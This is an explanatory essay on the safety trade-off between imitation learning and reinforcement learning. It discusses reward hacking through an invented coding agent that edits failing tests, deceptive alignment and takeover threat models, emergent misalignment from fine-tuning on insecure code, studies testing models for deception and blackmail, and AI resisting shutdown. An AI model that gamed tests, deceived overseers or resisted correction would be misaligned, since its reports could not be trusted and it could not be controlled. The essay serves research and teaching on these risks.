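# Imitating people or optimising reward: the safety trade-off in training AI systems to act

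## Imitation, reinforcement learning and unfamiliar situations

AI systems can learn to perform tasks such as steering a car or editing a computer program in two main ways. In imitation learning, developers record people doing the task and train the system to copy them. In reinforcement learning, the system attempts the task itself, a scoring rule gives each attempt a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers usually train large language models by imitation first, then by reinforcement learning.

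Researchers disagree about which method is safer, because the two fail in different ways. A system that imitates people stays close to behaviour people recognise, but a small mistake can lead it into situations that the records of human behaviour don't cover. A system that learns from reward has practised in the situations its own actions lead to, but it will also take actions no person would choose if they score well. One compromise is to optimise reward only within a measured distance of human behaviour.

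### Policies, trajectories and the two objectives

A policy is the rule by which a system picks its next action from what it has seen. It is usually a probability distribution: in situation s, the policy π gives each available action a the probability π(a | s), and the system draws one. Running the policy produces a trajectory, the full sequence of situations and actions from the start of a task to its end. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, a tutorial on learning from recorded data, write the probability of a trajectory as a product:

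p(trajectory) = p(s₁) × π(a₁ | s₁) × P(s₂ | s₁, a₁) × π(a₂ | s₂) × P(s₃ | s₂, a₂) × …

Here p(s₁) is the chance of starting in situation s₁, and each P term is the chance that the world moves to a particular next situation after a given action. The policy appears in the product at every step, so changing it changes which situations come up as well as what the system does in them. The distribution of situations under a policy is how often each situation occurs when the policy is run many times.

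*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) starts from the fact that a learner's actions alter its later inputs. This breaks the assumption, common to most of statistical learning, that examples arrive independently from one fixed source. A driving policy that drifts towards the verge gets its next camera image from the verge, whereas a program that mislabels a photograph still gets its next photograph from the same pile.

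Behavioural cloning is the simplest kind of imitation. It treats the demonstrations as a pile of situation–action pairs and trains a policy, by supervised learning, to predict the demonstrator's action. Its objective is to

maximise E[ ln π(a | s) ], where s and a come from the demonstrator's trajectories.

Here E is the average and ln is the natural logarithm. As *Data Quality in Imitation Learning* (2023) shows, this amounts to minimising a gap between the demonstrator's action probabilities and the learner's, averaged over the situations the demonstrator met. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, the best policy by this measure reproduces the demonstrator's habits in the same proportions, including rare and bad ones. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) says that cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, while Foster, Block and Misra (2024),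 in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, allow the demonstrator to be any policy and examine only how closely the learner matches it. The looser assumption seems right for questions of safety, since real demonstrators make mistakes and cut corners.

Reinforcement learning has a different objective:

maximise E[ r(s₁, a₁) + r(s₂, a₂) + … ], where the trajectory comes from π itself.

Levine and colleagues describe the policy gradient, the most direct way of maximising reward. The current policy runs and produces a batch of trajectories. For each action, the algorithm adds up the reward that followed and subtracts a baseline, such as the average. It then adjusts the policy to make actions above the baseline more probable and those below it less probable. The process repeats with the new policy. Researchers call the data on-policy because the system being trained generates it.

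Behavioural cloning and the policy gradient both work by changing ln π(a | s), the log-probability that the system takes action a in situation s. Cloning uses the demonstrator's actions and weights them equally, while the policy gradient uses the system's own actions and weights them by how well they turned out. Reinforcement learning therefore gives feedback on the situations the system gets itself into, including those caused by its mistakes, but its objective does not include what people do. The cloning objective depends only on what the demonstrator did, so it provides no feedback on situations the demonstrator never met.

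### A coding agent and a failing test suite

An invented example illustrates the difference with numbers. A coding agent (a language model that can read files, edit them and run programs) receives a software project whose tests are failing. The designers want the bug fixed but can't score that directly, so they use a proxy reward, a measurable substitute, which here is the chance that the tests pass at the end. Suppose people given this task behave as follows.

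| Action | How often people take it | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the bug | 70% | 0.6 |
| Ask for help | 29.9% | 0 |
| Edit the tests so that they pass | 0.1% | 1 |

Attempting a fix earns 0.6 on average because some honest attempts fail. An imitator that has perfectly learned these proportions edits the tests once in a thousand tasks, and its average proxy reward is 0.421 (0.7 × 0.6, plus 0.001 × 1). An agent that always attempted a fix would average 0.6. A pure reward maximiser edits the tests on every task, because that earns 1. This behaviour is the correct solution to the problem the designers posed, not a malfunction. Earning a high proxy reward in a way the designers did not want is usually called reward hacking.

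The percentages are made up, but developers do train coding agents in this kind of setting. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) describes how they build the training environments. They collect pairs of bug reports and fixes from public code repositories, reset each project to its state before the fix, and reward the agent if its version passes a set of hidden tests. Known hacks include modifying or deleting tests, writing code that handles only the inputs the tests use, and exiting early with a signal of success. The paper investigates a subtler hack, in which the agent finds the original fix in the environment instead of working it out from the code.

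### Two ways of leaving the demonstrations behind

Researchers call a system "off-distribution" when it faces something unlike its training data. When a system that acts is compared with human demonstrations, the term covers two quite different events.

A system is off-distribution by error when its own mistakes have led it into a situation absent from the demonstrations. Suppose the imitator, while trying to fix the bug, deletes a line on which another part of the program depends. The people in the demonstrations did not do this, so training has not directly shaped what the imitator does next. Ross and colleagues observe that a learner can meet completely different observations as soon as it makes one mistake, and Foster and colleagues describe small early deviations that lead a learner into regions where it imitates less accurately. In the worst case the errors compound, each making the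 next more likely. The system drifts into such situations without anything drawing it towards them.

A system is off-distribution by optimisation when the pursuit of higher reward leads it to actions or situations absent from human behaviour. The test-editing maximiser is close to the limiting case. People occasionally edit tests, so a single edit is only rare, but no human team would rewrite every failing test across a long run of projects. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) describes real examples. Researchers who rewarded a simulated humanoid for walking got bizarre gaits, and policies trained in simulators have earned high rewards by exploiting errors in the simulation, which would earn them little in the real world.

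A system trained by reinforcement learning may have practised thousands of times in situations that humans have no experience of, and may be highly competent in them. But without that human experience, there is no assurance that the proxy reward still tracks what the designers want. Optimisation also pushes the system towards actions whose value the proxy overstates, whereas random errors would only occasionally lead to them. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly warns that a policy that only maximises a reward learned from human judgements may exploit the errors in that reward.

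Levine and colleagues similarly distinguish two causes of distributional shift, the mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it later faces. They attribute it to the new policy visiting different states and, "more subtly", to "the act of maximizing the expected return". They discuss reinforcement learning from a fixed dataset, but the distinction also applies here.

The distinction between departures by error and departures by optimisation matters because their remedies conflict. Practice on the system's own trajectories reduces departures by error, since mistakes lower the reward and recoveries raise it, but it also makes departures by optimisation possible. Pure imitation prevents departures by optimisation because its objective contains no reward, but it gives the system no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. The claim that imitation keeps the system in familiar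 situations is therefore sound for optimisation but doubtful for error, and the reverse holds for reinforcement learning. An argument for either method that uses "off-distribution" without specifying which kind of departure it means can easily prove less than it appears to.

### Language models as policies

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token, a word or fragment of a word, given the text so far. *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) treats the text so far as the situation and the next token as the action. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token of an enormous body of text, most of it from the web, so it learns to imitate the people who wrote it. Supervised fine-tuning continues with the same objective on a smaller set of example answers. In *On a Connection Between Imitation Learning and RLHF*, Xiao, Yuan and colleagues (2025) state that supervised fine-tuning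 is equivalent to behavioural cloning.

Reinforcement learning comes afterwards, in two forms that Lambert (2025) compares in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, developers train a reward model to predict which response people will prefer, and the language model then learns to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the result, such as whether the answer to a maths problem matches the correct one or whether code passes its tests. The failing test suite is an example of this second form, and it shows that a checkable result can still be a proxy for the intended goal.

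The proportions have changed over time. InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe was standard around the launch of ChatGPT, used about 10,000 fine-tuning examples, most of them written by people, and then reinforcement learning on 31,000 prompts. Tülu 3, an openly documented model from 2024, used about a million fine-tuning examples, about a million preference pairs, and a small final stage of reinforcement learning on around 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, generated most of Tülu 3's fine-tuning examples. A model trained this way mostly imitates other AI systems, which have themselves been through reinforcement learning, rather than people. Companies have not released full details of the leading commercial models, but Lambert reports that they go through many rounds of training.

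How far a model can drift depends on the task. Lambert points out that in ordinary RLHF for a chatbot, the prompts come from a fixed dataset and the model's response does not determine the next prompt, so practitioners can treat a whole response as one action. Errors can then build up only within a single response. A coding agent is closer to the classical setting, because each command changes the files the agent sees next.

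The line between the two kinds of training also blurs somewhat. Xiao and colleagues prove that, under the usual model of human preferences, RLHF amounts to imitating the responses people chose. They add that supervised fine-tuning on those responses should in theory reach the same policy, but only with complete data and unlimited computation, conditions that rarely hold. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2025) hypothesises that RLHF works better in practice because the reward model can generalise and the language model learns from text it generated itself. The equivalence seems hard to extend to rewards for passing tests, where no person has chosen any response.

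### KL divergence

Talk of staying close to human behaviour calls for a measure of closeness, and the usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It compares a policy π with a base policy β, which is usually an imitator. For a single decision,

KL(π ‖ β) = Σ π(a) ln [ π(a) / β(a) ], summed over the actions a.

The KL divergence is the average logarithm of how many times as likely each action is under π as under β, weighted by how often π takes that action. Cohen and colleagues interpret it using an observer who watches the actions and tries to tell which policy produced them. When π did, the KL divergence is the amount of evidence for π that the observer should expect to get. With natural logarithms, this evidence is measured in nats, and each nat multiplies the odds in favour of π by e, about 2.7.

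For the reward maximiser in the example, only one term of the sum survives, because it takes only one action:

1 × ln (1 / 0.001) = ln 1000 ≈ 6.9 nats.

Seeing one edited test suite therefore multiplies the observer's odds that the agent is the maximiser rather than the imitator by a thousand. An agent that always tries to fix the bug is just as consistent, but its divergence is only ln(1/0.7), about 0.36 nats, because people usually try to fix the bug too. The perfect imitator's divergence is zero. If people never edited tests, the base probability would be zero and the maximiser's divergence would be infinite. As *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes, language models usually give every token some probability, so the divergence stays finite, although the probability of a whole passage can be extremely small.

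The order of the two policies in the KL divergence matters. KL(β ‖ π), with the base policy first, is infinite for the maximiser, because people often fix the bug and the maximiser never does. Behavioural cloning minimises the divergence in this order, with the demonstrator first, so it heavily penalises a learner for leaving out anything the demonstrator does. When developers add a KL penalty to the reward, they put the optimised policy first. This order heavily penalises doing what the base policy hardly ever does, but the penalty for dropping a common habit, such as asking for help, is small.

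The divergences add up over a whole task. The base policy and the optimised policy act in the same world, so dividing one trajectory probability by the other cancels the P terms in the trajectory formula, and the log of the result is the sum of the log-ratios for the actions. The divergence for the task is the average of that sum over the trajectories π produces. (Cohen and colleagues use a stricter version, which takes the worst case over everything the system might observe.) A KL budget caps this total. A cap of 6.9 nats would allow one complete switch to editing the tests, or a thousand successive decisions that each depart from the base policy by about 0.007 nats.

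## The case for imitating people as the safer method

The main argument for imitation is that a system which copies people well won't do things that people never do. Cohen and Hutter apply this to human extinction in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. They observe that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept extinction. An imitator that took control and then let everyone die would be easy to tell apart from a person on both counts. An advanced imitator will probably imitate people better than that, so it probably won't do this.

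Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators, which developers train to be as human-like as possible, with reinforcement learning agents that plan over the long term, which developers train to be as competent as possible. They want regulators to restrict the long-term planners without placing the same burdens on imitators. They also think that if training pushes a system towards being indistinguishable from a person, the burden of proof falls on anyone who claims that the result will be catastrophic, and that person has to defend every step of their argument.

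The same reasoning applies to smaller harms. Training by imitation gives a system no incentive to choose actions its demonstrator would not have chosen, whereas a system trained on human ratings or test results may find a creative but harmful way to score well. This argument does not cover cases where an imitator departs from its demonstrator's behaviour by mistake.

The safety of a training method depends more on how little freedom it leaves the agent than on whether it is called imitation or reinforcement learning. If developers reward the coding agent only when the tests pass at the end, training will strengthen any sequence of edits that ends in a pass, including edits to the tests. If they instead reward each edit according to how closely it matches what an experienced programmer did at that point, they are still using reinforcement learning, but the agent has almost as little freedom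 as it would under behavioural cloning. Imitation reliably removes that freedom because every example specifies what to do, not just what to achieve.

Cohen and Hutter's argument has a gap, because behavioural cloning hardly penalises a learner for occasionally doing something people never do. It minimises the KL divergence with the demonstrator as the first argument. Suppose a learner matches people perfectly in 999,999 decisions out of a million and does something no person would do in the remaining one. The divergence is −ln(0.999999), or about a millionth of a nat per decision. Developers would not notice so small a number, so a good training score would give no warning of the inhuman action, even though an observer could easily identify it when it happened.

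Seizing control would take a long series of well-chosen actions, which random slips would not produce. A tiny probability of inhuman actions is therefore not dangerous by itself, so the serious objections to Cohen and Hutter each rely on a proposed mechanism inside the imitator that would choose the actions needed to seize control.

### Two sources of competence

Steven Byrnes, who studies the safety of brain-like AI designs, explains why imitation might produce a better-behaved system. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026) asks how an AI system could manage something as difficult as founding a company and running it for years. Random actions would almost never succeed, so something must explain how the system finds the right ones. He thinks only two explanations work in practice.

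One explanation for an AI system's competence is consequentialism, in which the system has desires about how the future turns out and searches for actions that fulfil them. Byrnes argues that such a search is ruthless by default, because it uses any means available. Training such a system to think that lying is bad tends to teach it instead that getting caught lying is bad. The other explanation is imitation, in which the system predicts what a skilled person would do and does the same. The people it copies are mostly not ruthless, so an imitating system isn't ruthless by default either.

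In an earlier essay, *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes explains why imitation passes on people's habits of conduct along with their skills. He imagines a person with no social instincts who sees a stranger queuing for ice cream. This person learns where to get ice cream but gains no new motive, so they join the queue only if they already want some. Most people would also feel some pull to do as others do, but Byrnes attributes that to innate social drives, which an AI system wouldn't have by default. Pretraining, by contrast, directly makes a language model more likely to produce whichever word comes next in the text, whether or not it has any reason to. People who are friendly in writing are seldom preparing a betrayal, so the model mostly learns friendliness that lasts.

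Byrnes then gives what he calls an oversimplified sketch of how later training changes this inheritance. A pretrained model has a lot of lasting friendliness, a little friendliness that would turn into betrayal given the chance, and a good deal of incoherent or grumpy behaviour. Reinforcement learning from human feedback removes most of the incoherence and grumpiness. But human raters can't distinguish lasting friendliness from the treacherous kind, so the ratio stays about the same. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards selects for success by any means, so Byrnes expects it to increase the share of treachery. He bases this expectation partly on theory and partly on reports from heavy users that reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors.

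Byrnes still isn't optimistic, because he thinks that imitation alone can't reach superintelligence and that developers will turn to consequentialism to get there. His account also depends on the claim that current language models get nearly all their abilities from imitation, which other researchers dispute.

Imitation and consequentialism overlap, because people are consequentialists some of the time. They plan careers, military campaigns and crimes, and they write about them. A system can't imitate planners well without reproducing something like planning. Byrnes expects such a system to stay safe because human planning comes with human restraint, so his argument depends on the imitator learning both together.

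### Whether an imitator might contain a dangerous planner

David Krueger raised the possibility of an imitator learning the planning without the restraint. Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues in three steps:

1. A flexible learner that favours simple explanations, trained to imitate human decisions, should arrive at a good approximation of the process behind those decisions. That process involves planning.
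2. The learner probably won't get the process exactly right.
3. It may therefore end up running a planning process whose aims differ from people's. Such a process would probably have instrumental goals, such as acquiring resources, that help with almost any aim, and it could be dangerous.

Krueger gives the example of a person who plans over a limited period, or whose wants have a limit. An AI system learning to imitate this person might infer the same way of planning but without the limit. Krueger lists several reasons why the problem might not matter, including that small mistakes in imitation could be harmless and that developers could deliberately choose models that can't learn to plan. He says he is significantly uncertain about the whole issue.

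Cohen and Hutter attribute a somewhat different argument to Krueger, that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would", so a learner may adopt the optimal one wherever the data allow. They reply that a learner has to explain all its data at once. A model in which people act optimally in a few special contexts and like people everywhere else is more cumbersome than one in which they always act like people. They add that the optimal way to accomplish almost anything would begin with taking over the world to ensure success. Nobody in the data has done that, so even the most careful human work looks nothing like optimal planning.

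They also consider a learner that settles on an explanation close to the right one. They say an advanced learner will probably make a small edit to its explanation if that would improve its predictions. This reply applies most directly to Krueger's own post, in which the danger comes from an approximation error, not from the simplicity of optimal planning.

The strength of the reply depends on whether ordinary data would expose the error. Consider programmers who fix a bug, save the change and go home. A planner with the same immediate aim but no limit on how far ahead it plans would have reason to do much more, such as locking everyone else out of the project so that nobody could break the tests again. The data contain a great many records of programmers going home, and each is evidence against the unlimited planner. Krueger's argument is therefore weakest in its last step. An imitator will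 be wrong about people in some respects, but an error as large as a missing limit would make its predictions wrong in everyday cases, where training can correct it.

Cohen and Hutter's reply is weakest where the data give no evidence either way. Suppose the planner's limits hold in every situation people have faced and fail only when it has powers that no person ever had. Correcting this flaw wouldn't improve the predictions, so training wouldn't correct it. The remaining risk is narrower than the one Krueger described, but it arises in exactly the situations a powerful AI system might be in.

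#### Prediction and imitation

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI will probably be catastrophic, questions whether a system trained on human text will think like a human. He points out in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text can be much harder than writing it. Anyone can multiply two prime numbers and write down the product followed by the primes, but a model that has to predict the primes from the product must factorise it. People make mistakes without effort, but predicting a particular person's mistakes takes detailed knowledge of that person. Writers may spend days on a passage that the model has to predict as it goes along. Yudkowsky concludes that the training task is different from being human and harder, and that it would be surprising if models solved it by thinking as humans do.

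Yudkowsky is right that training keeps rewarding better prediction beyond the human level. But several commenters on his post objected that a fact about the training task doesn't establish what the trained model is. His argument is also about how a model thinks, while Cohen and Hutter's is about what it does. Yudkowsky himself compares the predictor to an actress playing someone less intelligent than herself. Her extra intelligence does no harm as long as she keeps to the part, and becomes dangerous only if she starts using it for her own aims.

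According to Cohen and Hutter, Yudkowsky has argued that a system that can simulate people reasoning from ends to means must contain the ability to reason that way, and that this part of the system will probably discover that controlling humans is the best means to its ends. Cohen and Hutter answer that a planning routine takes a goal, a list of available actions and a model of what those actions do, and returns a plan. If the routine simulates someone who wants to manufacture computers, it may return a list of emails to send, but it doesn't send them. To carry out a dangerous plan, the routine would have to treat the computer's own memory as the thing it acts on, and imitating people never requires that.

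A coding agent complicates this answer because it predicts the commands a person would type, and the computer then runs them. If the imitation is good, those commands can do only the damage a person might have done with the same access.

#### Deceptive alignment

A planner with aims of its own would also have to survive training. Evan Hubinger and colleagues proposed in 2019 that it could do so by behaving well until training ended, a possibility they called deceptive alignment. They were writing about reinforcement learning. Cohen and Hutter restate the argument for an imitator, roughly as follows:

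1. Training adjusts the parameters of a neural network until it gives high probability to the actions people took.
2. One network that would achieve this simply simulates a person in each situation.
3. Another network contains a planner with some unrelated long-term goal. The planner believes that it is running on a computer on Earth, that poor imitation during training will change its parameters, and that its outputs will affect the world once training is over.
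4. The planner therefore makes the network imitate well, to protect its parameters.
5. After training, it takes control in order to pursue its goal.

Both networks fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine which one training will produce. Cohen and Hutter note that Hubinger and colleagues claimed only that deceptive alignment might happen, not that it was likely.

Cohen and Hutter first reply that the planner would have no grounds for the beliefs in step 3. An imitator in training receives a recorded situation, outputs its probabilities, and has its parameters adjusted. Its outputs never affect what happens in the recording. A planner inside the network would exist only because it helped with the current prediction, so the simplest model of its own actions would cover only the current computation. The planner would need to know a great deal about Earth to predict people, but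 it might not represent itself as able to act there. Cohen and Hutter give much the same reply to a 2008 argument by Yudkowsky that a predictor needs a goal-directed part to steer its attention, and that this part would seize the world's resources to improve its predictions.

Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would gradually remove the planner. During training, its only useful job is to let the human-simulating part of the network produce the output. A component that always answered "yes" would do this equally well, and the planner's parameters would be more useful for improving the predictions. The planner can't protect those parameters, because its only real choice is whether to endorse the simulation, and refusing would lead to larger changes. Cohen and Hutter concede that the argument is not conclusive, since it depends on the network's design. If the planner and the simulation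 share parameters, they expect the planner to decay in the same way, but more slowly. They compare this to a network that learns to identify both pictures and music, then gradually gets worse at identifying music once the musical examples stop.

The case for deceptive alignment in imitators is weakest on how the planner would arise. It depends on a long-term goal forming during training that rewards only the next prediction. This seems unlikely for a pure imitator, though Cohen and Hutter haven't shown it to be impossible, and neither side offers an experiment.

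The reply about beliefs is persuasive for pure imitators, but it relies on the system's outputs having no consequences during training. That stops being true once developers add reinforcement learning. The coding agent's commands then change the files it sees next, and modelling the effects of its own actions can help it earn reward. Its pretraining text also includes a lot about how developers train and deploy language models. Cohen and Hutter's conclusion is therefore most secure for systems trained by imitation alone, but the leading language models also go through reinforcement learning.

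### Imitating bad behaviour

A faithful imitator also copies people's lies, thefts and shortcuts, such as the occasional edited test in the coding example. Cohen and Hutter's argument doesn't cover harms of this size, because it relies on the harm being something no human has ever done.

Human writing also includes many stories in which an AI system takes over the world, and a model might come to treat its own situation as one of them. Cohen and Hutter attribute a version of this worry to the writer Gwern Branwen. They reply that human authors don't know how to take over the world, so a faithful continuation of such a story won't contain a plan that works. That is a good answer to the worry about takeover, but a story without a workable plan can still teach a model that AI systems deceive their users.

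#### Fine-tuning on insecure code

Betley and colleagues showed in 2025 that a model can generalise broadly from a narrow fault. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on their study, they took language models that already behaved acceptably and fine-tuned them on conversations in which the assistant's answers contained code with security vulnerabilities. Afterwards the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave toxic and otherwise harmful responses to general prompts unrelated to the fine-tuning data. This effect, which researchers call emergent misalignment, was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model specialised for programming.

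Betley and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did fine-tuning on insecure code that the conversation presented as educational. The models in the educational comparison learned to write flawed code without becoming harmful in other ways, so the flaws can't be the whole cause. A plausible explanation is that, without the educational framing, the model infers what sort of character would slip vulnerabilities into someone else's program, and then behaves like that character elsewhere.

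The fine-tuning was ordinary behavioural cloning, yet it produced behaviour that appeared in none of the demonstrations. This counts against the simplest argument for imitation, that an imitator does only what its demonstrators do. A defender could answer that people who sabotage code probably do behave badly in other settings, so the model's behaviour was still human-like. Even so, developers who rely on imitation need to consider both what their examples contain and what those examples imply about the demonstrator.

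#### Training on stories about AI systems

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on text about AI affects how language models behave. They compared four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first learned from ordinary text. The second learned from text with most discussion of AI filtered out, which removed about 9% of the pretraining documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and film summaries, about AI systems in high-stakes situations. These documents made up about 1% of the total. The AI chose the harmful option in one version's documents and the acceptable option in the other's.

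Tice and colleagues then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation, such as designing a successor system, and offered an aligned and a misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the 2,671 questions drawn from articles and similar material. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks and had no matching documents, so they tested whether the effect would generalise. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any further training.

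| Training text | Article questions | Textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about aligned AI added | 9% | 6% |

The drop from 45% to 31% suggests that ordinary writing about AI makes an imitator somewhat worse. Adding more bad examples had a small effect, and only on questions similar to the documents. Adding good examples had a much larger effect, which carried over to the textbook questions. This effect persisted after Tice and colleagues fine-tuned all four models on example conversations and then on pairs of better and worse answers. When they also instructed the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model that had read about aligned AI chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. This improvement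 came with a drop of two to four percentage points in average scores on seven tests of general ability.

In one exception to the pattern, the model trained on text about misaligned AI behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text after both had the same further training. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier to remove in later training. They also found that the good examples did not prevent emergent misalignment. Their questions were short and offered only two options, their models were far weaker than the leading ones, and they did not use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

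OpenAI researchers filled some of these gaps two months later in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026). They used a larger model, similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, and added the documents in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and the final training. They trained one copy on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI, another on 230,000 about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning problems. The researchers left out safety training so that it wouldn't obscure the documents' effect.

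On Tice and colleagues' own questions, the three models ranked in the expected order, though the differences were smaller. The pattern did not hold on less similar tests. In conversations that tested for deception, blackmail and other misconduct, the model trained on text about misaligned AI mostly scored about as well as the one trained on text about aligned AI, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither. OpenAI also tested the models as agents, including on coding problems that they could pass only by cheating. Averaged over the agent tests, the three models did not differ significantly.

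These results equally weaken the worry that imitators will act out fiction about malevolent AI and the hope that good examples, added before reinforcement learning, will keep a model well behaved afterwards. OpenAI calls the experiments preliminary. It notes that 340 million tokens of documents may have been too few, and that the documents may have made the models better at recognising tests rather than better behaved.

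The experiment also bears on Byrnes's sketch. Scores on all the conversation tests except blackmail improved as reinforcement learning went on, even though the training rewarded only correct answers. If selecting for competence steadily increased treachery, we would expect those scores to show at least some sign of it. A treacherous model might score well on purpose, but OpenAI's result is no evidence that this happened.

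### Whether safe motives have to be human-like

Much of imitation's appeal comes from the assumption that a powerful AI system will be safe only if its motives resemble ours. Joe Carlsmith disputes this in the eighth essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*. He is responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that current methods will give AI systems a tangle of alien drives, and that this will lead to disaster if the systems are powerful. Carlsmith finds it plausible that the motives will be alien but doubts that disaster will follow.

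He uses "human-like" to mean built from human concepts, whether or not any human has the motive in question. An AI system devoted to making as many paperclips as possible would count as human-like if it understood paperclips as people do. Cohen and Hutter mean something different, since they care whether the system's behaviour can be told apart from a person's.

Carlsmith's main reason is that how accurate an AI system's values need to be depends on its job. If developers gave a system control of the long-term future, a small flaw in its values might be ruinous, because it would optimise the flawed values extremely hard. He thinks developers should instead build systems that follow instructions and reject opportunities to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown or seize power. The motives that matter for this purpose concern the system's actions, not long-term outcomes. For example,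 such a system checks whether a proposed statement is a lie and, if so, doesn't make it, rather than trying to minimise the number of lies in the future.

Carlsmith thinks that rejecting forbidden actions is closer to labelling photographs of cats than to searching for the most cat-like image possible. Image classifiers recognise cats differently from people, as shown by doctored images that fool the software but not people, yet they still label most new photographs of cats correctly. The differences would matter much more in a search for the most cat-like image, because the search would lead to images where the classifier's concept of a cat differs from the human one.

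Carlsmith also imagines two AI systems that both behave honestly in training. One is guided by honesty as people understand it, and the other by a slightly different concept he calls "schmonesty". The second system will depart from honesty in some situations, but not necessarily in those where lying would help it gain power. Similarly, two people with slightly different ideas of honesty can both be trustworthy in an emergency. Carlsmith adds that current models already carry their good behaviour over to new situations fairly well. If their motives are alien, alien motives are compatible with at least that much reliability.

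Carlsmith sees several ways this could fail. People will want some AI systems to pursue goals over years, such as making money, and a capable system will then tend to look for ways round its constraints. If it won't lie, it may find a harmful strategy that involves no lying. A constraint can also be too weak to hold under temptation, or so strong that the system becomes useless. Alien motives make all of this harder to predict, and they might lead a system to fake good behaviour during training. He thinks it is extremely dangerous to rely on superhuman systems with alien motives, and he is optimistic mainly about systems of intermediate ability when developers can restrict their opportunities to go rogue.

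If Carlsmith is right, human-like behaviour is a less valuable safeguard than Cohen and Hutter's argument suggests, because a system could depart from it in many ways and still reject the actions that matter. But he also sees a different role for imitation. Pretraining on human text teaches a model what people mean by honesty and harmlessness before any reward has shaped its behaviour, and he thinks this makes those concepts more likely to form part of its motives.

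Imitating people is a poor way to teach an AI system to accept correction, which is one of the behaviours he most wants. He notes that people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, even though they do not want to wipe out humanity. An AI system that copied people in this would resist shutdown and changes to its values. To avoid this, developers will have to train the system on examples of behaviour that few people would choose for themselves, or use another method.

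## The case for reinforcement learning: small imitation errors add up

Cohen and Hutter's argument for imitation concerns a system that copies people well. The main argument for reinforcement learning is that every trained copy is slightly wrong, and its errors compound over a long task. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) worked out how much this can worsen the system's performance.

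### How the cost grows with the length of a task

Their result applies to a task of T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1. In the simplest version, the demonstrator always takes the same action in a given situation, and any other action counts as an error. The imitator's error rate, ε, is its chance of an error per step, averaged over the situations the demonstrator meets. Supervised learning can measure and reduce this number. But ε carries no information about how the imitator behaves anywhere else, so the calculation assumes the worst:

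1. Until its first error, the imitator has done exactly what the demonstrator would have done, so it is still in the demonstrator's situations. The chance that its first error comes at step t is therefore at most its error rate at that step on the demonstrator's situations.
2. After the first error, the imitator could be anywhere. At worst, that step and all the later ones cost 1 each, which adds at most T to the total.
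3. The error rates for the T steps average ε, so they sum to Tε. Multiplying this by the worst-case cost of T gives an extra cost of at most T²ε.

An imitator that got back on course immediately would pay only for the errors themselves, at most 1 for each, or Tε in total.

For example, suppose that ε is 0.01 at every step and that every step from the first error onward costs 1. The chance that the imitator has made an error by step t is 1 − 0.99ᵗ. Adding these chances over all T steps gives an expected cost of T − 99 × (1 − 0.99ᵀ).

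| Steps in the task (T) | Expected cost if it recovers at once (Tε) | Expected cost if it never recovers | Upper limit (T²ε) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.53 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 37 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 901 | 10,000 |

An imitator that can't recover from errors spends about seventy times as many steps off course in a 100-step task as in a 10-step task. The growth then slows, because the number of steps off course can't exceed the length of the task. By 1,000 steps the formula's upper limit is too high to be informative, but the imitator still spends nine-tenths of the task off course.

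This is a worst case, but some problems do behave this way. Ross and colleagues cite an example by Matti Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before it. If the program errs 1% of the time when given the correct previous item, by Kääriäinen's formula it gets about 29 items in 100 wrong when it has to rely on its own predictions. Foster and colleagues later showed that cloning with the usual log-probability objective can avoid the quadratic growth under certain conditions. But in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can grow exponentially when actions vary continuously, as a steering angle does.

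Most real tasks fall somewhere between instant recovery and none. Ross and colleagues use a number u for the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over straight afterwards. In driving, u is small if the worst mistake leaves the car a metre out of its lane, since a competent driver can correct that within seconds, but close to T if the car can go over a cliff. An imitator's extra cost is then at most uTε, where ε is its error rate in the situations its own actions lead to. For the cost to grow only in proportion to T, the mistakes must be recoverable and the imitator must know how to recover from them, but behavioural cloning gives it no practice at recovering.

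### Asking the expert what to do next

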